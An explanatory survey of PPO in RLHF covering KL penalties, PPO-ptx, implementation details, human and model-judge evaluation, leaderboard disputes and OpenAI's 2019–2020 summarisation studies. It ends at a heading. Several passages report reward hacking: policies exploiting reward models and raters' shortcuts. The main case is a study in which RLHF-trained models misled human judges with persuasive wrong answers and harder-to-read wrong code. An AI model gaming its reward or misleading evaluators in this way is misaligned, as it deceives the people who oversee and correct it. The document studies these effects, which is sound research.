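PPO for language models restrains the policy in two ways. Clipping keeps it near the version that generated the current batch, but small changes from each batch could still add up to a large one, so a KL penalty also keeps the policy near the reference model throughout training. The 2017 PPO paper tested a different KL penalty, which measured distance from the previous version of the policy. Schulman and colleagues offered it as an alternative to clipping and found that it worked less well.

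Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three purposes. The first was to preserve variety. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer gives those tokens far higher probabilities than the reference model does, so the penalty lowers its reward. Stiennon and colleagues add that the remaining variety helps the policy explore, since PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy generates.

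The KL penalty is also meant to keep the answers close to text that the reward model can score reliably. The reward model learned from comparisons of particular models' outputs, so its scores for very different text may mean little.

The third job applied only to the 2019 style tasks, where the reward covered style but not coherence, so the penalty had to preserve "coherence and topicality". Ziegler and colleagues expected training on the style reward alone to produce incoherent text, and they found that letting the policy move further from the starting model brought higher rewards but less natural samples.

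The penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting model but does not prevent it. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with models of 1 billion parameters, the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio over many answers, reached about 50 and 85. At a β of 0.05, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.3 points. The reward model's scores rose by more than that, so the penalised reward, which PPO is meant to maximise, was higher than in the other runs. But the summaries contained long strings of words with no spaces between them, and a model used as a judge rated them poorly.

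The choice of β therefore affects output quality. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of values and had people rate the results. Ratings were poor at both 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 for most of its runs but lowered it to 0.0325 for reward models of 70 billion parameters. The lower value helped only with these larger reward models. This fits the penalty's second purpose, since a policy can safely move further from its starting point if the reward model is more reliable.

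Tuning β is only a partial remedy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges. A weaker penalty improved PPO's gold score, but correcting the reward model as the policy changed improved it more at the same distance from the starting model.

#### Adjusting the penalty during training

A fixed β doesn't lead to a fixed distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they instead chose a target distance and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

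$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

In the code for the style tasks, the target KL divergence was 6 and β started at 0.15. Over a 24-token continuation, this target means that the policy's tokens are typically about 28 per cent more likely under the policy than under the starting model. If the measured divergence is 9, the error is 50 per cent, but the controller caps it at 20 per cent and raises β by 2 per cent. At that rate β takes 35 batches to double, so the controller corrects a lasting drift but hardly reacts to one unusual batch.

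Most developers have since dropped the controller. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* kept β fixed and noted that most recent implementations did the same.

#### When the two restraints conflict

As training moves the policy away from the reference model, it becomes harder to keep the policy close to both the reference model and its own latest version. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that this rules out some good policies. Such a policy might be a safe step from the current one but too far from the reference model.

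They tested the idea by giving PPO two KL penalties, one for distance from the starting model and one for distance from the latest version, with a setting that divides the weight between them. On 1,000 test prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, a model judge preferred ordinary PPO's answers to the starting model's 81 per cent of the time. The figure was 88 per cent with both penalties and no clipping, and 90 per cent with both penalties and clipping. Part of this gain could come from a weaker penalty on distance from the starting model. However, the versions with two penalties also got more reward at the same distance from the starting model, which a weaker penalty alone wouldn't explain.

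He and colleagues also cite work that removes the penalty for diverging from the reference model, for example when the reward is verifiable, such as a check of whether an answer is correct. A verifiable reward involves no reward model that training could exploit, so one of the main reasons for the penalty no longer applies.

### Adding pretraining text: PPO-ptx

InstructGPT's first PPO models lost some of GPT-3's abilities, and most of the loss came in the PPO stage. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 69.8 when given a few worked examples. The score fell to 65.9 after supervised fine-tuning and to 52.0 after PPO. Scores for translation from French to English fell similarly, from 39.9 to 35.1 and then to 26.6.

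Ouyang and colleagues responded by adding ordinary next-token prediction to the objective. They called the result PPO-ptx:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma_{\text{ptx}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The first part is the penalised reward, with the supervised model as the reference. The second part rewards the policy for giving a high probability to text from GPT-3's original training data. Its weight is γ_ptx, which is unrelated to the discount. For each update, the program computed the PPO gradient and then the pretraining gradient, multiplied the second by 27.8 and added the two. Training used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote.

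With this addition, the SQuAD score returned to 69.9 and the translation score to 36.8. The recovery was smaller on some other tests. On DROP, a test whose questions need some arithmetic, GPT-3 without worked examples scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2. Supervised fine-tuning had already cut GPT-3's score to 15.8.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which holds the policy closer to an earlier model, on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even with β at 2, 100 times the default, the losses remained, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the program calculates the KL penalty only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so the penalty doesn't directly restrain what the model does with other kinds of text, which the pretraining examples cover.

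Unless the paper states otherwise, "InstructGPT" means the PPO-ptx models, so its main results don't come from PPO alone. But labellers liked the models about equally with and without the pretraining text, and the exact weight given to that text hardly changed their ratings.

### Implementation choices that change results

The formulas leave many decisions to the programmer. Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 of them when they rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation project, and published their PPO settings.

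| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled in total | 1,000,000 | Length of training |
| Answers per batch | 512 | How many answers the policy writes before it changes |
| Minibatches per batch | 1 | How many parts the batch is split into for updates |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | How often training reuses the same answers |
| Learning rate | 0.000003, falling steadily | Size of each update |
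| KL coefficient (β) | 0.05 | Price of moving away from the starting model |
| Discount (γ) | 1.0 | Weight of later rewards |
| λ | 0.95 | Reliance on actual rewards over the value model |
| Policy clip (ε) | 0.2 | Range of ratios that still earn credit |
| Value clip | 0.2 | Similar limit on the value model's changes |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.1 | Emphasis on training the value model |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | Randomness of the answers |

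These settings give about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates. Most of the values come from OpenAI's 2020 study. *REBEL* (2024), which compares PPO with other methods on the same summaries, also uses the same batch size, number of passes, clip, λ and β. Huang and colleagues' main change was to use one learning rate for every model size and every stage of training, whereas OpenAI had chosen a separate rate for each size. InstructGPT's settings differed more, with a β of 0.02, a temperature of 1 and a single pass over each batch.

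It is unclear which posts OpenAI used for PPO. Huang and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had reused the 116,722 posts from supervised training, so they went through those posts between eight and nine times. The appendix to the 2020 paper describes the larger set of 287,790 posts, which a million answers would cover fewer than four times.

**Starting the value model from the reward model.** A value model that starts from the reward model can already judge a summary to some extent, and Huang and colleagues report that this greatly improves the first updates to the policy. Its early predictions are still inaccurate, because it has to make one at every token, and those before the end marker are nearly all negative, whatever the answer's quality. Whitening the advantages removes only the part of this error that all tokens share. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from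 Human Feedback* suggests that inaccurate early values may be why its own method worked better after a longer initial period of PPO.

OpenAI's 2019 project and Huang and colleagues both turned off dropout, a common training technique that randomly disables parts of a network at each step. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a slightly different probability each time. The ratios then differ from 1 before any training has taken place, and the KL penalty is applied even though the policy hasn't changed.

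An answer that reaches the length limit without an end marker has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave every such answer −1. They believe OpenAI did the same in 2020, as it had in 2019 for continuations with no full stop in the right place. The rule trains the policy to finish within the limit, and their trained models did learn to end their summaries. But a finished summary can score below −1. Two summaries they printed from a small supervised model scored −3.4 and −4.0 under their largest reward model, so a policy that writes summaries like those would get a better score by never finishing.

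OpenAI's 2019 code also whitened the rewards, which meant rescaling them in each batch to a standard spread while keeping their average. Huang and colleagues trained models with and without this step. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and a model judge preferred them less often. This difference in preference largely disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length, so whitening had lowered the win rate mainly by making the summaries shorter.

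When the policy generates text at a temperature below 1, likely tokens become more likely. The program has to use these adjusted probabilities in its later calculations too. When Huang and colleagues omitted the adjustment from those calculations in an informal test of the 2019 code, the policy moved away from the starting model faster than expected and performed worse.

The most surprising difference came from the implementation of Adam, the standard algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. OpenAI's 2019 code used TensorFlow's version. Most later projects use PyTorch, whose version adds a small constant at a different point in the formula. Huang and colleagues replayed the start of training with the same data and settings in both. The PyTorch version made much larger early changes. Clipping took effect 4.4 times as often, and the policy moved about six times as far by an approximate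 measure of KL divergence. The extreme ratios of 1.81 and 0.40 came from this version, while TensorFlow's stayed between 0.74 and 1.23. In full training, the two versions performed about equally well with the smallest GPT-2 model, but with the largest, PyTorch's version caused sharp jumps in KL divergence, which reached 17.5 in one run against the target of 6.

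## How people and model judges score the quality of outputs

Most of the evidence on how PPO affects output quality consists of judgements about pairs of texts. Its value depends on what the judges were asked, which texts they compared and how well they could check them.

### Comparisons, ratings and labels

Paired comparisons produce a win rate, which ranks two models but doesn't measure how good either is. A model can win 70 per cent of comparisons even if both write badly.

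Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to write down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the Reddit post. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed after reading the post. The labellers then recorded which summary they preferred, and how confidently, on a nine-point scale.

Ratings on a fixed scale show how good an output is, as well as how it ranks against others. Under the 2020 rubric, a summary is coherent if it is "easy to understand and free of English errors". A summary that added even a trivial detail missing from the post could score at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy. For news articles, the researchers told labellers to care less about how smoothly the sentences ran, because the reference summaries had started as bullet points. Coherence scores for news and for Reddit posts are therefore not directly comparable.

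Yes-or-no labels record particular faults. Besides an overall rating from 1 to 7, the labellers who assessed InstructGPT for Ouyang and colleagues recorded whether each output:

- failed to follow the correct instruction or task
- was inappropriate for a customer assistant
- contained a hallucination, meaning made-up information
- satisfied a constraint in the instruction
- contained sexual content
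- contained violent content
- encouraged, or failed to discourage, violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm
- denigrated a protected class
- gave harmful advice
- expressed an opinion
- expressed a moral judgement

Only the first four came up often enough to show statistically significant differences between models, and even for those the researchers combined the results for all model sizes. They had earlier dropped a label for "potentially harmful" outputs because labellers had to guess how customers would use the text. The researchers told labellers to put helpfulness first when comparing outputs for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the final win rates don't measure quite what the reward model learned.

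Fixed benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers, so a program can usually mark a model's responses. They are easy to repeat and can reveal drops in performance that raters don't notice. Labellers liked InstructGPT's PPO models about equally with and without the added pretraining text, but the largest model scored 52.0 on SQuAD without it and 69.9 with it. Benchmarks cover only part of what people ask for, however. Classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent of customers' requests in Ouyang and colleagues' sample, while open-ended writing and brainstorming, which have no answer key, made up about 57 per cent.

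### Intervals and Elo scores

Suppose raters prefer a PPO model's output to a supervised model's in 210 of 300 comparisons, or 70 per cent. If the comparisons are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{300}} \approx 0.70 \pm 0.05$$

The result is compatible with a true win rate of about 65 to 75 per cent. Halving this range would take four times as many comparisons.

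Developers often convert win rates into Elo scores, a scale that comes from chess. A win rate of p corresponds to a gap of

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 70 per cent win rate corresponds to a gap of about 147 Elo points, and the ends of the interval correspond to about 106 and 193. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, so a one-point lead in a reward model's score equals about 174 Elo points. On both scales, only the differences between scores have meaning.

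The comparisons are often not independent. If 300 comparisons come from only 30 prompts, ten for each, a prompt that suits one model affects ten results. This dependence multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons per prompt and ρ is the correlation between choices on the same prompt. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.2, the interval widens from about ±5 points to nearly ±9. The same problem arises when a few raters make most of the choices.

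Elo scores can also rank models that were never compared directly, assuming that the score gaps between models add up. InstructGPT's results allow a rough check of that assumption. Against the supervised model, InstructGPT won 73.4 per cent of comparisons, and a version of GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, won 29.8 per cent. These win rates place InstructGPT 176 Elo points above the supervised model and the FLAN model 149 points below it. A total gap of 325 points implies that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87 per cent of the time, but in direct comparisons it won 78 per cent (±4). For a model trained on T0, another public collection, the same calculation gives 88 per cent, but the actual figure was 79. One possible explanation is that raters sometimes choose carelessly, which pulls lopsided results towards 50 per cent.

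### Opponents, prompts and raters

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of opponent, which can matter more. Putting worked examples in GPT-3's prompt cut InstructGPT's Elo lead over it from about 300 points to 156, a change well outside the confidence interval of either result. For most comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues used the largest supervised model as the common opponent because its quality was near the middle of the group. If every model beats the opponent nearly all the time, the win rates hardly distinguish between the models.

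The choice of prompts can also favour one model. Ouyang and colleagues tested on prompts that customers had written for earlier InstructGPT models. They hadn't used those customers' data in training, but they thought the prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. When the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, the results changed little.

To check whether the result depended on its original raters, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. However, both groups were hired through the same companies, so the check is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

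Labellers' standards can also drift over a long project. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the human-written reference summaries in most batches, and found that the rate at which labellers preferred each stayed roughly constant.

### Faults that raters overlook

Raters can agree with each other and still miss the same faults. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten types of error, while another group gave the same outputs an overall rating from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

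Hosking and colleagues then tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers marked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
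|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the confident answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The crowdworkers had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only £0.60 for each pair of answers. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks weren't strictly unbiased, though the bias would have to be very large to explain an elevenfold difference.

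Raters also gave assertive answers higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, so a reward model trained on such ratings may reward confidence itself. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training directly by having people judge outputs from 7-billion-parameter models before and after PPO. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each output and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten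 minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. For the programming tasks, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, which they chose to imitate how their raters checked code. The programming experiment is therefore not strictly RLHF, because the reward did not come from a model of human judgements.

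| Task and reward | Rise in approval after PPO | Wrong outputs approved before PPO | Wrong outputs approved after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from public votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after PPO, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed. Raters spent slightly longer on the PPO model's programs, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. After PPO, the wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic.

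*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and casts doubt on the cause. It found that the training program had cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given no passage. Neither it nor the model being trained could reliably tell which answer was right, so PPO could reinforce almost nothing but persuasive arguments.

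Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the reward model trained on public votes. They supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during PPO. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, the model learned to do little better than guess, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two versions. Wen and colleagues told them that the information was limited on purpose, to imitate people who can't read everything they judge.

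The rerun doesn't change the finding that the original raters approved more wrong answers after PPO, but it undermines the conclusion that ordinary RLHF produces this result, at least for the questions. The programming experiment had a milder form of the same flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

#### Whether better raters would solve the problem

Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-motivated annotators would reduce these errors, but they didn't test this. Their own checks offer some support, since careful readers found several times as many factual errors as crowdworkers did. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, paid them by the hour so that they gained nothing by rushing, and dismissed the least reliable. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. However, leaving out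 the choices of labellers who agreed less often didn't improve the reward model.

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study had relevant experience and earned $3 instead of $1.50 for a correct judgement on a question, but they still approved about two-thirds of the model's wrong answers after PPO training. They had very little time, and the researchers didn't test whether more time or expertise would have helped. Time to check seems at least as important as skill or pay, but none of these studies varied the three separately.

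### Model judges and length

A model judge can compare thousands of outputs in the time a person takes to read a few. Its measured agreement with people can differ greatly between single choices and whole rankings. ArenaHard, for example, uses a model judge on 500 fixed prompts, with no human labels. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), its results have a 98.6 per cent correlation with those of Chatbot Arena.

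A judge can reach a correlation that high and still agree with people on far fewer than 98.6 per cent of pairs. If a judge reversed people's choice at random in a quarter of all pairs, a model that people prefer 70 per cent of the time would get a win rate of 60 per cent, and one that they prefer 60 per cent of the time would get 55 per cent. The judge would still rank the two models correctly, because random errors average out over many prompts, but the gap between them would halve.

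Errors in a consistent direction don't cancel out. Some judges favour the answer shown first, and others the one shown second. Researchers can largely correct for this by presenting each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did when PaLM 2 labelled their training data. They can also count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

Length is harder to deal with, because swapping the order doesn't help and a longer answer is sometimes better. People have this preference too. Hosking and colleagues' raters gave higher scores to longer answers until repetition became a problem. One way to correct for length is to fit a model of the judge's choices that includes it:

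$$\log\frac{P(\text{A preferred})}{1 - P(\text{A preferred})} = a + b\,(\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B)$$

The corrected win rate is the model's prediction when both answers are equally long, which depends only on a. Suppose model A wins 70 per cent of comparisons with answers that are always 100 words longer than its opponent's, and other comparisons suggest that 100 extra words add 0.4 to the log-odds of winning, ln(p/(1 − p)). A win rate of 70 per cent has log-odds of 0.85. Without the extra length, the log-odds would be 0.45, which is a win rate of 61 per cent. Length would then account for nearly half of the Elo gap.

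Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length in human ratings as early as 2020. Their PPO models wrote longer summaries than the human-written references. Controlling for length lowered the models' win rate against those references by about 5 points, to about 65 per cent for the larger model. Length also accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model.

A win rate corrected for length can still be too low or too high. If a summary is longer because it covers an important point the other one missed, the correction removes part of a real improvement. The correction also doesn't account for other features that may sway a judge, such as a confident tone.

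### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, lets anyone type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. The operator turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Voters write new prompts, so developers can't train on a fixed set of answers. But voters get no shared instructions and don't have to check the answers.

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million of these comparisons and found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

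Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. In one test, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. A 17-point gap corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 52 per cent, and Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the two confidence intervals overlap. But that noise is enough to move a model several places up the ranking.

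The two sides disagree much more about how much a developer gains from testing many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena calls the simulation arbitrary and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Most of this disagreement is about how widely the versions' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten versions is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. A gain of 100 points from ten versions therefore requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while Arena's estimate implies about 5. The duplicated model's intervals, roughly ±21 points, suggest that voting noise alone produced a standard deviation of about 11 points in that test. A standard deviation of 65 points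 would have to come mostly from real differences in how much voters like the versions. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find the version people prefer.

That defence depends on voters' preferences being a good measure of quality. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version on the leaderboard was different from the public one. The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made clear that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). The operator added the public version to the site and promised to revise its rules.

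Developers may also gain from the data Arena gives them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of this data. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's supervised fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a model judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain would be the same with human voters.

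Singh and colleagues recommended that the operator publish every score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. The policy that LMArena, as the operator was then called, published in May 2025 did neither. But if a developer tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, the policy marks the model's score "provisional" until the released version has collected 2,000 new votes. Those votes play no part in choosing the version, so they are unaffected by any luck in the earlier votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models from June 2025 and, from July, all the votes behind the public leaderboard, which would let outsiders recalculate the scores.

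## Developers' studies of story continuations and summaries, 2019–2020

In two early studies, OpenAI used PPO to train models whose summaries raters preferred to human-written ones. In the first, from 2019, the researchers disagreed with their raters about which summaries were better. For the second, in 2020, they changed how they collected human judgements and used larger models.

### Continuing a story

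Ziegler and colleagues first had GPT-2 continue excerpts from books of fiction. Each excerpt was 32 to 64 tokens long, and the model wrote up to 24 more tokens, about one sentence. Raters from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw four continuations of each excerpt. For one task, they picked the most "positive and happy" continuation. For the other, they picked the one with the most vivid physical description, not counting details about abstract facts.

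One excerpt ends with three characters walking up to a police station counter, where a senior constable is studying some papers. In one of the untuned model's continuations, a character introduces herself and her friend. After training for positive sentiment, the model had the constable smile with twinkling eyes and wave them in.

The researchers tested the models on 1,024 new excerpts and took the majority choice of three raters on each. With a reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons, raters preferred the PPO model's text to the untuned model's 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for description. They also preferred the happiness model's text 77 per cent of the time to that of a PPO model whose reward came from a classifier of Amazon reviews. Positive sentiment in product reviews is apparently a poor guide to what people find cheerful in a story. More human data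 hardly helped, since raters preferred the output of models trained on 20,000 comparisons to that of models trained on 5,000 only 52 to 53 per cent of the time.

These win rates measure style, and two of the study's failures show that coherence depended little on the reward. When the researchers trained a model on the review classifier without a KL penalty, it wrote strings of words such as "easily easily easily". In another run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. Its text still read as natural language.

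### The summariser that learned to copy

Summarization was harder than story continuation. Ziegler and colleagues used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the sites' own highlights as reference summaries, and Reddit posts, with summaries written by the posters. They started PPO from the pretrained model, so it never trained on the reference summaries. The main models used 60,000 human choices for each dataset. The researchers collected these choices while PPO was running, so that raters saw recent output, and retrained the reward model 19 times during that process.

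The developers then compared the PPO model with several alternatives, including lead-3, a program that copies the first three sentences of the text.

| Opponent | Raters preferred the PPO model, Reddit | Raters preferred the PPO model, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before PPO | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after SFT on the references | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 after SFT and then PPO | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
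| First three sentences (lead-3) | 45% | 40% |

Raters preferred lead-3, which only copies the first three sentences of a text, to the human-written references 97 per cent of the time on Reddit and 89 per cent on news. Both rates were higher than the model's, which makes the model's own win over the references less impressive.

The PPO model had learned to summarize mostly by copying. About 71 per cent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries, and 98 per cent in its news summaries, came whole from the source. The researchers called their models "smart copiers" because the models chose where to copy from. The news summaries began with the article's first three words 78 per cent of the time, but only 1.4 per cent of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Fully charged:". The model may not have learned this from PPO, because GPT-2 already skipped such openings before the training.

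Copying did have one real benefit. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model and dataset for statements that the source didn't support.

| Model | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before PPO | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 96.9% | 83.6% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT, then PPO | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
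| PPO only | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that wrote their own sentences often swapped names or combined facts that didn't belong together, whereas a sentence copied whole from an article is usually accurate. The raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so the reward model would probably favour copied text.

That doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied text to the human references. According to OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers themselves found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They suspected the raters were working as fast as they could. Checking whether a summary copies the article takes much less time than judging whether it is good, so raters could save time with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

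Careless rating was hard to catch because labels were collected live. Scale AI had to return judgements within about 30 minutes, and by the time it identified a careless rater, some of that person's choices could already have been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues admit that they failed to detect and penalise the behaviour.

The final evaluation couldn't expose the problem either, because the raters came from the same workforce that had supplied the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". A high win rate shows that the reward model learned what those raters choose and that PPO then trained the policy to score well on it. If the raters use a shortcut, the policy learns to exploit it, and the same raters reward it again in the evaluation. The win rates for the story tasks have this weakness too. The researchers printed samples of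 the models' output so that readers could judge for themselves.

The results were also noisy. On Reddit posts, raters preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to one trained on 30,000 only 40 per cent of the time. That is 10 points from an even split, and sampling error with 1,024 posts would explain only about 3. The researchers thought chance differences between training runs were the largest source of variation, but repeating runs with human raters was too expensive for them to estimate it.

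The model that had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before PPO is the most informative, because later projects adopted that order. Raters didn't compare it directly with the SFT-only model, but they compared both with lead-3. On Reddit, they preferred lead-3 to the SFT-only model 97 per cent of the time and to the SFT-then-PPO model 75 per cent of the time. On news, the figures were 89 and 85 per cent. PPO therefore seems to have made the supervised model's summaries more attractive to raters, at least on Reddit, without making the model mostly copy from the source text. The number of accurate summaries out of 30 rose only from 8 to 11 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news.

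### New labelling and larger models

In their 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues started PPO from a supervised model and trained only on Reddit posts, using models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They stopped collecting labels during PPO and instead gathered comparisons in batches, which left time to check the labels. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and kept it frozen while the policy trained.

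The larger change was in how the researchers worked with labellers. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, says that labellers in the 2019 project had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. This time the company hired about 80 contractors, trained and monitored them, and talked to them in individual video calls. The researchers also spent a long time reading summaries before settling on a definition of a good one.

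It is impossible to tell which of these changes mattered most. Anonymous reviewers noticed this in their reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), which NeurIPS published. One asked whether the researchers had tested their claim that collecting labels in batches worked better than collecting them live. Another wanted a direct comparison with the 2019 method to show how much the new system had improved.

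The main test compared each model's summaries with those the Reddit users had written.

| Model | Labellers preferred it to the human reference |
|---|---|
| 12B, SFT only | 43% |
| 1.3B, SFT then PPO | 61% |
| 6.7B, SFT then PPO | About 70% |

The small PPO model did better than a supervised model nearly ten times its size. Both had trained on the same human-written summaries, so demonstrations don't explain the gap. But the references are a modest standard, since labellers who rated summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality gave them top marks only 23 per cent of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model got top marks 20 per cent of the time, and the PPO model of the same size 45 per cent, though OpenAI notes that some of the PPO model's summaries were inaccurate.

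The PPO models were trained with extra human data. OpenAI could have controlled for this by spending the same amount on excellent demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, but didn't because of the cost. The supervised models instead learned from what Reddit users had written, so some of the gap between 43 and 61 per cent may reflect the quality of the human data rather than the training method.

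In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues compare PPO with best-of-N sampling, in which the supervised model writes N summaries of a post and a program keeps the one with the highest reward score. This method doesn't change the model. They report, without giving figures, that labellers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality when their average reward was the same. If so, the improvement came mainly from the reward model, and PPO was one way of using it. PPO's practical advantage is that the finished model has to write only one summary, although training the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. Summaries eventually got worse as PPO pushed the reward higher.

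### How much coherence improved

The PPO models scored higher than the supervised models for coherence, accuracy and coverage, and the clearest improvement was in coverage.

PPO had little room to improve coherence, because even the models without it scored high on the 7-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues chart the average scores but give no figure for the gain. Outsiders can calculate it, along with its margin of error, from the individual ratings in the "axis_evals" folder of *summarize-from-feedback*, OpenAI's public repository for the study.

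The ratings suggest that PPO changed what the summaries contained more than it improved their coherence. Supervised models of this size already wrote summaries that were easy to understand, and PPO made them somewhat easier. Across the models, overall quality rose and fell closely with coverage.

Researchers still use the 2020 definitions, though not always with human labellers. In 2026, He and colleagues used them almost unchanged when they prompted a language model to choose between two summaries.

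### The effect of length

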